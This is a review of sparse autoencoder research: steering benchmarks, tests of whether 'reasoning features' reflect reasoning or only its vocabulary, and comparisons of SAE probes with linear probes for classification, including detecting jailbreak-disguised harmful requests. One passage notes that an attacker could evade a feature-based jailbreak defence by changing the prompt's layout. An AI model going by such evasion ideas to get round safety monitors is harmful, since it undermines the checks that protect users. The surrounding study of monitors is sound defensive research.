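*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of steering methods. One of its authors, Potts, defends interpretability as a way to improve models. The benchmark tests whether a method can make a model bring a given concept, such as baseball, into its answer to an unrelated instruction, not whether the model can solve a problem. One of the prompts for producing its texts includes the instruction to relate the response to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent".

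A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

In one example, Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model with a feature for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The answer got 1 for fluency and 2 each for the concept and the instruction, so its overall score was 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5, a little below the ordinary average of 1.67. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. When they steered with a feature for China and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended sights in Beijing. That answer got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0 overall.

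On this measure, *AxBench* found that simple baselines outperformed SAEs, and that prompting worked much better than SAE steering or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. This is evidence against SAEs as a general steering tool. It is weaker evidence about mathematics, where naming the desired behaviour in a prompt doesn't give the model the answer.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the SAEs did badly partly because of how the benchmark chose and used their features. It relied on machine-written labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, and applied every feature at the same strength. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used the tags that people had put on their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They matched features to tags, dropped tags that appeared fewer than 50 times, removed features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50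 best matches for each forum and layer. They then tried 20 strengths for every feature, with 20 responses at each. They repeatedly chose a strength using three quarters of the responses and scored it on the rest.

With these changes, SAE steering on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* and matched it on several forums, but it still fell short of prompting. The features brought in the intended concept almost as well as prompts did, so most of the remaining gap must come from weaker fluency and instruction following. Jørgensen and Hansen accept this gap and call feature steering "controlled damage". They consider it more useful for checking labels than for production.

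The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because the LoRA score is for the original benchmark's concepts, while the new SAE scores are for Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher with the tags than with the Neuronpedia labels, possibly because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason. Jørgensen and Hansen also began with all the features in an SAE and kept those that best matched some tag, whereas a developer usually begins with a particular concept, and the SAE may have no good feature for it. Still, their results show that a poor choice of feature or steering strength can make SAEs look worse than they are.

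### What a fair test would need

Each method should get the same number of attempts on the same tuning problems, because a long search can produce a gain by luck. Li and colleagues recommend six features for the distilled Llama and plotted results at five strengths, so a full search would cover 30 combinations. If none had a real effect, and each changed 30 of the 300 GSM8K answers, with each change equally likely to fix an answer or break one, the net change would have a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5 answers. If the 30 results were independent, the best would gain about 11 answers on average, or 3.7 points. Luck would add less than that in practice, because real combinations resemble each other, but the reported gains on this sample were also smaller, at 2.3 to 3.0 points.

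The researchers should therefore choose the feature and strength on one set of problems and report the score on another. If they try 30 settings for the feature, they should also try 30 prompts, 30 settings for a direction made without an SAE, and 30 settings for features picked at random as a control.

Steering should be compared with the best available prompt, which on GSM8K means one with at least the eight solved examples. An even more useful test, which Xie didn't try, would be to steer a model that already has those examples in its prompt. If steering one feature then raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 27% to 32%, it would be adding something that a good prompt hadn't. If the score stayed at 27%, the feature would probably be a weaker substitute for the examples.

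Xie set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so rerunning the test would give nearly the same answers. A better repeat would vary the examples used to find the feature, change the tuning set, and sample several answers per problem at a normal temperature. Ideally, it would also use a newly trained SAE, because Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

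Finally, the steered and unsteered models should write equally long answers. Researchers can let the unsteered model continue, as in budget forcing, until it has used as many tokens as the steered one, or compare the two at several fixed limits. These limits should be high, because under a low limit a direction can raise the score just by making the model finish sooner, or lower it by making the model check its work more carefully. Li and colleagues cut answers off at 2,500 to 3,500 tokens, depending on the benchmark, while Fang and colleagues report that reasoning on AIME problems averages about 15,000 tokens.

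## Whether "reasoning features" track reasoning or its vocabulary

Most of the steering studies found their features by comparing two kinds of text, or by looking for activity on words such as "wait". Either method may pick up features for the vocabulary of reasoning rather than reasoning itself. For example, a feature for the word "wait" could be active on both "Wait, that can't be right" and "Wait for the bus", though only the first involves reasoning.

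Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026, presented at ICML) tested whether "reasoning features" track reasoning or its vocabulary in six open models in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* None of the features they examined in detail met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. This is good evidence that contrasting texts doesn't establish what a feature represents. It is weaker evidence that SAEs contain no reasoning features, because the criteria were strict and a language model judged whether features met them.

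### Three criteria and a hundred candidates

By their definition, a genuine reasoning feature meets three criteria:

- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
- It stays inactive on text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- It stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

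Ma and colleagues used the first criterion to choose candidates. They took 1,000 samples of reasoning from solutions to hard mathematics problems, and another 1,000 from answers to general questions. They compared each set with 1,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and articles. Every sample had at most 64 tokens, and a feature's score on a sample was its highest activation on any token. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d:

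d = (mean score on reasoning − mean score on ordinary text) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation of the scores. If a feature averages 5 on reasoning and 3 on ordinary text, and s is 2.5, then d is 0.8. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The team repeated this in 22 configurations, which differed in model, layer, dataset or ranking method, and kept up to 100 top features in each. In the 14 main configurations, the average d of these features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so they separated reasoning from ordinary text. But a feature for reasoning in general should rank high on both reasoning datasets, and in the Gemma 3 models the two datasets shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features at the same layer.

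### Inserting a few tokens into ordinary text

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens and short phrases on which each candidate feature was most active. They then inserted a few of these into ordinary passages, for example by putting three tokens at the start or scattering them throughout. They tried eight insertion methods, compared 500 passages with the tokens to 500 without, and classified each feature by the largest d that any method produced.

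| Effect of the inserted tokens | Share of all 1,400 main candidates (%) | Range across the 14 main configurations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Large (d of 0.8 or more) | 44 | 23–66 |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12 | 6–16 |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18 | 14–25 |
| Negligible | 26 | 10–55 |

In each main configuration, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded at least weakly. In the other eight configurations, between 43% and 96% did.

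These totals make the effect look stronger than it is, because they include small effects. If the scores follow a normal distribution and d is 0.2, a passage with the inserted tokens scores higher than one without them only 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the tokens do nothing. The 44% with large effects are more convincing, but in the two older Gemma 2 models, the effect was large for only 1% to 8% of candidates.

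Still, the inserted tokens often activated the features as much as real reasoning did. Averaged over the main configurations, d was 0.97 for the tokens and 0.89 for reasoning text. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, where the tokens had one of their weakest effects, they raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. But the median rose from 26 to 69, less than half the 144 on reasoning text.

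### The search for counterexamples

The inserted tokens had a negligible effect on 364 of the main candidates. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these candidates from each configuration, 248 in all, and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples.

Gemini received a feature's top tokens and some passages that strongly activated it, and guessed what pattern the feature detects. It then wrote texts that fit the pattern but contain no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning that had activated the feature. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if its activation exceeded half of the feature's highest value on the reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if its activation fell below 5% of that value. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round for up to ten rounds, stopping early once it had three false positives and three false negatives. It then judged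 whether the feature was genuine.

One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active on a solution that worked out how many stamps Lily had left after losing one. Gemini's analysis showed that the feature responded to the word "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". It was just as active on "First, I need to wipe the table", but inactive on a paraphrase of the solution that did the same subtraction.

Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them. It also rejected all 126 features that the team examined in the other eight configurations.

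Some of the counterexamples are debatable. One false positive describes someone assembling a bookshelf who works out which board goes at the bottom by looking for pre-drilled holes. Gemini counted this as text without reasoning, but it is a simple case of practical reasoning. In one false negative, the original passage was a plan for discussing the ethics of AI, but the paraphrase only stated that the risks are greatest when developers collect data, so a planning feature should be inactive on the paraphrase.

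The test is also very hard to pass. Gemini could write 50 texts of each kind, all aimed at a feature's suspected weakness, so a feature that was right on 95% of ordinary passages might still fail. Ma and colleagues call their definition intentionally strict. They did not try the procedure on a detector already known to track reasoning, so it is unclear whether anything would pass. The samples were also only 64 tokens long, which is enough for a phrase like "First, I need to" but rarely enough for a model to make a mistake, notice it and correct it.

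The team also did not test the exact features from the steering studies. Li and colleagues selected features by comparing two versions of the same solution, and Fang and colleagues selected them by their effect on the output. Comparing reasoning text with the Pile is cruder, because the two also differ in subject and style.

A measure that needs no language model as judge supports the distinction between features that respond to single tokens and those that depend on context. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, calculated how much a small change to each token in a passage would change a feature's activation. If p(t) is token t's share of the total influence, the feature's nonlocality is the entropy of those shares:

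H = −Σₜ p(t) log₂ p(t)

H is 0 if one token has all the influence, and 3 if eight tokens share it equally. Lin and colleagues randomly paired context-dependent reasoning features with token-driven ones, and the context-dependent feature had the higher nonlocality in 73% to 84% of pairs. A feature with high nonlocality draws on many tokens, but those tokens could still reflect style rather than reasoning.

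### Why an SAE may keep the cue and lose the rest

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect features for vocabulary. They model an activation on reasoning text as

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g stands for everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. It is random, spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, and its average squared length is 1. All k directions are at right angles, and the SAE already has a feature for each. It then chooses strengths zᵢ that minimise

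‖h − Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

This is the usual trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity. Because the directions are at right angles, the SAE can set each strength separately. The best choice moves every strength towards zero by λ/2, and sets it to exactly zero if it was smaller than that. The cue loses only λ/2, however large k is. The varied part consists of many small strengths, and most of them can disappear. The theorem limits its expected energy, meaning the sum of its squared strengths after this step:

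expected energy kept ≤ b²Ψ(u), where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b) and Ψ(u) = √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u

With b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the SAE removes 0.1 from every strength. The varied part starts with an expected energy of 1. If it covers 100 directions, a typical strength is 1/√100, or 0.1, which gives u = 1 and a bound of about 0.48. If it covers 900, a typical strength is about 0.033, which gives u = 3 and a bound of about 0.003. The exact values, from a formula in the proof, are about 0.15 and 0.0004. In both cases, a cue of strength 1 drops to 0.9 and keeps 81% of its energy.

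The theorem shows that this can happen, but not that it does in real models. In the theorem's model, the cue is the only thing that stays the same across all reasoning, so a reasoning feature has no other stable direction to represent. If a language model had a direction for "my last step may be wrong" and used it regardless of wording, the SAE would keep it as easily as the word "wait". Whether such directions exist is disputed. Ma and colleagues say the theory is meant to motivate their experiments and leaves out how SAEs learn their features.

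### Combinations of features and longer passages

Ma and colleagues tested only single features. They acknowledge that a feature could respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, or that information about reasoning could be spread across many features.

*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) gives some evidence against the second possibility, at least for ordinary SAEs. The researchers trained a network to predict properties of a reasoning step from the combined features of all its tokens. For most properties, the network did about as well as simple statistical baselines. An SAE trained on whole steps did much better, but two of the properties it predicted almost perfectly were the step's length and its first token, which are matters of wording.

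Training SAEs on single tokens may therefore be part of the problem. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead averaged a model's activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained an SAE to reconstruct the average. One "wait" in a passage of 128 tokens contributes less than 1% to that average. After they removed the cue words, this SAE still detected backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach and tries another, with a recall of 66%, compared with less than 5% for two SAEs trained on single tokens. In random samples of 1,000 features, 34.8% of the new SAE's features represented a concept that surface wording couldn't explain, compared with 17.2% for a standard SAE. Recall doesn't count false alarms, and Gemini's search for counterexamples would be a harder test. But the result is a good reason not to generalise from token-level SAEs to all SAEs.

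### Good reasoning or a finished answer

Researchers can mistake things other than wording for reasoning. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for features of good reasoning by using rewards from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and a program scores each attempt. On a scale from −1 to 3, they labelled attempts scoring at least 2 as good reasoning and those scoring at most 0.5 as bad. They trained an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 1,000 attempts of each kind.

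The silhouette score measures how well the features separate the two groups. It is near 1 for tight, distinct clusters and near 0 for groups that overlap. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. Keeping only the features that individually distinguished the groups, and compressing those into a map, raised it to 0.79. Much of this rise comes from the selection itself, because the features were chosen and the separation was measured on the same attempts.

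The good and bad attempts also differed in ways that have little to do with the quality of the reasoning. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good attempts and 69% of the bad ones. All the good attempts closed their reasoning section, compared with 83% of the bad ones. The median length was 1,211 words for good attempts and 453 for bad ones. Nagilla and colleagues call this the solution-completeness confound, because a feature that seems to detect good reasoning may only detect a finished answer.

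They tested how well such cues separate good attempts from bad ones by training classifiers without the model's activations. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random good attempt above a random bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier using all three cues had an AUC of 0.70, though this varied a lot between splits of the data. A classifier based on the words in the text reached about 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out attempts.

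Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects completeness. Their word-based classifier still scored 0.83 after they removed the words that mark an answer or the structure of the text, which suggests that other vocabulary matters too. In either case, the separation doesn't show that the SAE found features of good reasoning.

An SAE trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups. None of its features passed the selection threshold, which suggests that the first SAE's features were specific to the selected attempts. The study is small, with single runs and only 500 training steps for the SAE. A stricter comparison would use only finished attempts of similar length. Based on the reported percentages, at least 520 of the bad attempts have both a boxed answer and a closed reasoning section, which should be enough data to try this.

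### When a mislabelled feature raises the score

Steering with a feature for finished answers could still raise a model's benchmark score if the model often runs out of tokens before it answers. Similarly, a feature labeled "noticing an error" might only make the word "wait" more likely, but the model may then check its work, using abilities it already had, and get more answers right. In both cases, the gain is real but the label gives the wrong explanation for it. Ma and colleagues' results therefore weaken the claim that steering works by strengthening reasoning, but do not cast doubt on the reported gains. They also give engineers a reason to try typing such words directly, as Xie did with "If" and "Since".

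Ma and colleagues ran a small steering test on the top three mathematics features at layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B. They used AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, as benchmarks.

| Feature used for steering | AIME 2024, correct out of 30 | GPQA Diamond, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 (26.7%) | 37.9 |
| 1053 | 6 (20.0%) | 13.6 |
| 0 | 3 (10.0%) | 20.2 |
| 578 | 8 (26.7%) | 33.3 |

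AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and the standard error of the unsteered score is about 8 points. Even the drop from eight correct answers to three could be chance. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the first two features clearly lowered the score. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so feature 1053 probably stopped the model from giving usable answers.

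The team tried only one steering strength, twice the feature's highest activation on reasoning text. Both Xie and Li et al. found that accuracy falls when steering is too strong. The test therefore can't show that these features would fail at a lower strength, and it doesn't contradict the gains that others found after tuning.

Lin and colleagues' steering test, run on the distilled Llama with MATH-500, is more informative because it included random features. Steering with high-nonlocality features raised accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with 3.8 for low-nonlocality features and 3.6 for random ones. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on what the features represented. High-nonlocality features outperformed random ones by one point, or five problems out of 500. Lin and colleagues describe the advantage of high-nonlocality over low-nonlocality features as only marginally significant, and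 say that the gains are specific to this model.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the same model's activations and found that it wrote "wait" more often while its text stayed coherent. This might explain why random features helped. Perhaps almost any mild disturbance makes this model check its work more, but neither team tested whether that caused the higher scores.

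Mislabelled features can be useful outside mathematics too. Lin and colleagues examined features that earlier researchers had used to defend models against jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request. Most of the effective features responded to position in the text rather than to harmful intent. The defence worked, but accurate labels still matter in practice because an attacker might get around such a defence by changing the prompt's layout.

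A feature with a correct label isn't necessarily useful either. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) compares the tokens that a feature's direction should make more likely with the text that activates the feature (the input score) and with the feature's effect on the model's writing (the output score). Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the intended concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour aren't the best for producing it.

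Some steering seems to do more than make a word more likely. According to *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025), features that influence whether a model writes "wait" also shape how it reasons. Ward and colleagues derived a steering direction from a mean activation difference instead of an SAE, using activations from the original Llama 3.1 8B about 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began in a text. Adding this direction to the distilled reasoning model made it backtrack more, although the direction doesn't directly raise the scores of "wait" or "but". Adding it to the original Llama had no such effect.

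Their main measure of backtracking was itself a count of the words "wait" and "hmm", but they checked it against judgements by people and GPT-4o. The direction was good for causing backtracking, but when they used it as a probe, it detected backtracking poorly. It was often present in the activations when the model wasn't backtracking, and sometimes absent when it was.

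## Classifying with features, compared with plain linear probes

SAE features could have the opposite strengths to Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction, and be useful for measuring even where they are bad for steering. A natural test is to compare them with a linear probe on classification tasks, such as detecting spam or harmful requests. In most careful comparisons so far, the probe has done at least as well as the features.

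### Why a few features might be enough

An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain any information about the text that isn't already in the activation. With plenty of correct labels, a linear probe should therefore be hard to beat. Researchers hoped that features would help when labels are few, unbalanced or wrong, or when the data changes after training.

A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B sets a separate weight for each of the several thousand entries in an activation vector. With 20 labelled texts, many sets of weights separate the two categories perfectly, and most of them depend on chance patterns in those texts. A classifier with only 16 features has fewer ways to fit chance patterns or wrong labels. If one of its features really represents the category, that feature should stay active when the wording or subject changes.

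But someone has to use the same few labels to find the right features. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, and each is active on a random 10% of texts, whatever their category. With two examples of each category, the chance that a given feature is active on both positive examples and neither negative one is 0.1² × 0.9², or 0.0081. On average, about 133 useless features would separate the four examples perfectly. With five examples of each, the expected number falls to 0.1. So features might help with ten labels, but they are unlikely to help with four.

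### 113 datasets and four difficult conditions

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested these hopes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at ICML. They collected 113 binary classification tasks, ranging from simple ones, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page. They ran the tests on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B. Each probe used only the activation at the last token of the text.

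To build an SAE probe, the original team compared each feature's average strength on positive and negative training examples, kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences, and trained logistic regression on those. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) points out that this method ignores differences in scale between features. Suppose one feature averages 50 on spam and 45 on other mail, with much overlap, while another is always 3 on spam and 0 on other mail. The method ranks the first higher, although the second separates the categories perfectly. According to Tyagi and Heimersheim, the original team found that correcting for scale helps only with fewer than 32 features, so this weakness probably hurt the 16-feature probes but not the 128-feature ones.

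There were five baselines, all trained on raw activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the activations' main directions of variation
- nearest neighbours, which uses the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each baseline. They scored every method by AUC.

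An SAE probe might score best on some tasks by luck, and an engineer has to choose a method before seeing the test results. The team therefore used a test they call the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they picked the baseline with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on the test data. They then repeated the process with the SAE probes added to the baselines. If an SAE probe leads the best baseline by 0.92 to 0.90 on validation data but trails it by 0.87 to 0.89 on test data, adding the probe lowers the test AUC by 0.02. Counting the tasks on which an SAE probe had the best test score would not show that loss.

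With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced categories, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected as much, and then tried four harder conditions:

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
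| Unbalanced categories | 5% to 95% positive examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of training labels corrupted | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Lower on average |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with, for example, translated texts or altered names | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often lower |

The team compared the methods directly in the last two conditions because the validation data no longer resembled the test data. They got similar results on Llama in the first three conditions and didn't repeat the fourth on that model.

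The test with few labels is harder to interpret than the others. With very little data, most methods had a perfect validation score, and the team broke ties in favour of SAE probes, so the procedure often chose an SAE probe by default. But in a direct comparison, the best SAE probe also scored lower on average than the best baseline. Scores generally improved with more features and with SAEs that had more features active at once, the opposite of what one would expect if a few features were enough.

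A feature for living rooms failed on shifted data because it was inactive on the French translation of "living room". It identified English texts containing the phrase almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the test texts into French. Karne found the same kind of gap with Serbian.

Kantamneni and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight features per task by the relevance of their labels, so that they could remove those that seemed irrelevant. Keeping only the top feature raised AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, but pruning failed on a third. The gains were small compared with the drop caused by the shift. On the living-room task, o1 ranked a feature for laboratory equipment last, yet that feature did slightly better on the French texts than the living-room feature (0.648 against 0.640).

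### Gains that disappeared against stronger baselines

Four of the five researchers had published a more favourable account of SAE probes in 2024. They write that even in their own analysis, better baselines overturned early conclusions that favoured SAEs.

The clearest example concerns pooling, which combines information from all the tokens of a text. In 2024 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting text related to biological weapons. The SAE probes used each feature's highest strength on any token, and the baseline used the highest value of each entry of the raw activations across tokens. But single entries of the residual stream have no privileged meaning, and Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that this baseline works poorly.

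They built a better one, an attention probe, which learns both which tokens matter and what evidence each provides:

score = Σₜ wₜ (hₜ · v), where wₜ = exp(hₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(hₛ · q)

Here hₜ is the activation on token t, and q and v are vectors that the probe learns. Suppose a text has three tokens, with values of 0, 3 and 0 for hₜ · q, and −1, 4 and −1 for hₜ · v. The middle token gets a weight of about 0.91, and the score is about 3.5. A probe on the last token alone would give −1 because it doesn't use the middle token's activation.

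SAE probes that read only the last token beat the last-token baselines on 2.2% of datasets. The share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes pooled features across tokens but the baselines still read only the last one. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines included an attention probe, so much of the apparent advantage came from the unequal comparison. The paper describes a random sample of 60 datasets, but these percentages match one, nine and four wins out of 46, so they depend on only a few datasets.

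Features also looked useful for finding errors in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, but logistic regression on the raw activations picked out clearly mislabelled sentences too. One feature was active on sentences such as "He will can go", which is labelled grammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 sentences and disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, a classifier using only this feature did much better than logistic regression. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the rest.

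In another dataset, a feature for punctuation helped distinguish text by ChatGPT from text by people, because the ChatGPT samples more often ended with a full stop. The team later found the same cue without an SAE, by running a linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looking at where it was most active. The feature was still the easier way to notice the problem, since public catalogues already have labels and examples for it. A linear probe combines everything into one direction, so it might miss a cue that is only the second or third most important.

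### Disguised harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a similar result in 2025 for detecting harmful user requests, including those disguised by a jailbreak. They expected a classifier that used a few features to cope better with new jailbreaks, because it would be less able to pick up incidental patterns.

They trained probes on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 requests. The harmful requests came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team added four jailbreaks to harmful requests and made some harmful-looking requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

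The shifted test set had 3,850 requests from other sources, with two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks, such as listing synonyms for key words. It also included innocent requests that models often refuse by mistake.

The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. The best single feature didn't fit even the training data. An SAE probe with about 20 features fitted the training data and did nearly as well on similar requests, but it was distinctly worse on the shifted data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

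Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations, its AUC on the shifted set was 0.048 lower than that of a probe on the original activations. The share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from one in 1,000 to about one in 20. The probe on the reconstructions could use everything the SAE had kept, so the small number of features can't explain its lower AUC. On requests similar to the training data, the gap was only 0.002.

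The features did help the linear probe by exposing a flaw in the data. An early version of the feature-based classifier relied on a feature for question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless data contained questions. They removed such differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have used the same cues and done worse on new data. The linear probe scored 0.999, so even a perfect score from the feature-based classifier would have been close to a tie.

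The team listed several possible explanations. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have failed to learn the right ones. Misleading patterns may also have features as clear as those for the real patterns, in which case using fewer features wouldn't favour the right ones.

They then decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority and work on other subjects, such as comparing a model before and after further training. They said the probing results were disheartening but would not have led to this decision on their own. Other teams had also found that SAEs were no better than simpler methods for steering or removing dangerous knowledge. The few successes were mostly on rather artificial tasks, and SAEs had known defects, such as features that miss much of the text their labels describe. The team still considers SAEs useful for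 investigating datasets and puzzling behaviour, but thinks the field has invested too much in them.

### The dispute over the task

Marks replied that even a perfect SAE might not help with this task. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts. He thought the arguments for that idea were already fairly weak, so its failure was weak evidence about SAEs in particular. He argued that a fairer test would have people read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use, as in SHIFT.

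Neel Nanda, a member of the team, answered that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a slightly lower score than the linear probe's, but he thought a large gap suggested that the SAE had not found the right concepts, either because the SAE was poor or because harmful intent isn't a single concept. He also stressed that many results had changed his mind, and agreed that the field could choose better tasks.

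Marks is right that the experiment tested several assumptions at once. But the loss in the rebuilt activations is a problem with the SAE itself, whether or not a few concepts are enough. The fairer test he proposes has barely been tried. Kantamneni and colleagues came close when they let o1 choose features by their labels, but they used only three tasks and no human judge. Nanda and Rajamanoharan also worked on that paper, so the two negative results aren't fully independent.

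### Toxic comments in several languages

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (EMNLP 2025). They used three versions of Gemma 2 on tasks such as detecting jailbreaks, unsafe instructions and toxic comments. For each SAE feature, they added up its strength over all the tokens of a text and recorded 1 if the total was above 1 and 0 otherwise. A logistic regression then classified the text using these values for all the features.

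The baselines were a linear probe on the last token's activation and a classifier based on word frequencies. The metric was macro F1, the average of each category's F1 score, which weights rare and common categories equally. SAE features scored above 0.8 and often beat both baselines. For toxic comments in several languages, the paper reports scores of 0.85 to 0.90 for SAE features and 0.80 to 0.85 for linear probes across different amounts of training data.

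A more detailed table in the same paper shows almost no difference on that task:

| Macro F1, SAE features / linear probe | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original languages | 0.759 / 0.772 | 0.794 / 0.792 | 0.766 / 0.765 |
| Gemma 2 9B, translated into English | 0.763 / 0.771 | 0.798 / 0.794 | 0.771 / 0.766 |
| Instruction-tuned, original languages | 0.754 / 0.755 | 0.784 / 0.770 | 0.751 / 0.755 |
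| Instruction-tuned, translated into English | 0.761 / 0.761 | 0.778 / 0.776 | 0.753 / 0.747 |

The SAE features score higher in seven of the 12 comparisons, lower in four and the same in one, and both methods average 0.769. These scores are lower than the ranges above, probably because they include classifiers trained in one language and tested in another. Gallifant and colleagues also acknowledge that their method has the highest peak scores but varies more, and that selecting 10 to 50 features gives a higher average.

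SAE classifiers trained on English comments worked reasonably well on Spanish, Russian and German ones, but their F1 was 15% to 20% lower than that of classifiers trained in each language. Translating the comments into English first didn't work better than training in the original language. The most useful features also differed between languages. The reported overlaps imply that two languages typically shared about two to eight of their top 20 features.

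This is compatible with the failure of the living-room feature, because a classifier that depends on one English-only feature has no other feature to use in French, while one with thousands of features can use any that respond in both languages. The transfer therefore shows that the features as a set contain information common to several languages, but not that individual features represent a concept in every language or that linear probes transfer less well.

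### Pooling, tuning and the strength of the baseline

The three studies used models from the same family, and many of the same public SAEs, but compared different things:

| | Kantamneni and colleagues | Smith and colleagues | Gallifant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens the SAE probe reads | Last token, or all tokens in the pooling test | All tokens, or the end of the request | All tokens |
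| Features used | 16 or 128 | 1 to 50 | All, as 0 or 1 |
| Main baseline | Best of five methods, plus an attention probe in the pooling test | Linear probe | Linear probe on the last token |
| Outcome for SAE features | No average gain | Worse on shifted data | Often better |

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Gallifant and colleagues summed the SAE features over the whole text but gave the linear probe only the last token's activation. A transformer can carry information forward to the last token, but it may not carry everything a classifier needs, such as an insult early in a long comment. The sum over all tokens would still include that insult. When Kantamneni and colleagues made the same unequal comparison, SAE probes won about nine times as often as before, and an attention probe removed more than half of those wins.

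Pooling may not fully explain why the two papers' results differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note that both papers examined pooling, and that isolating the cause of the difference would require using the same model, data, feature selection and classifier. Pooling also made little difference for Smith and colleagues, who suspect that the model had already gathered the relevant information at the end of the request.

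Tuning could also matter. Kantamneni and colleagues chose the layer where their baselines did best, which favoured the baselines, but they also chose SAEs and numbers of features partly by test scores, which favoured the SAE probes. Replacing feature strengths with 0 or 1 made their probes worse, but they did this after taking each feature's maximum over the text, while Gallifant and colleagues added the strengths up first. A feature with a strength of 0.3 on each of five tokens passes the threshold of 1 when its strengths are added up, but not when only the maximum is used. A direct test would compare Gallifant and colleagues' full method with an attention probe or, more simply, with a linear probe on activations averaged over the text.

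### Newer SAEs and newer tests

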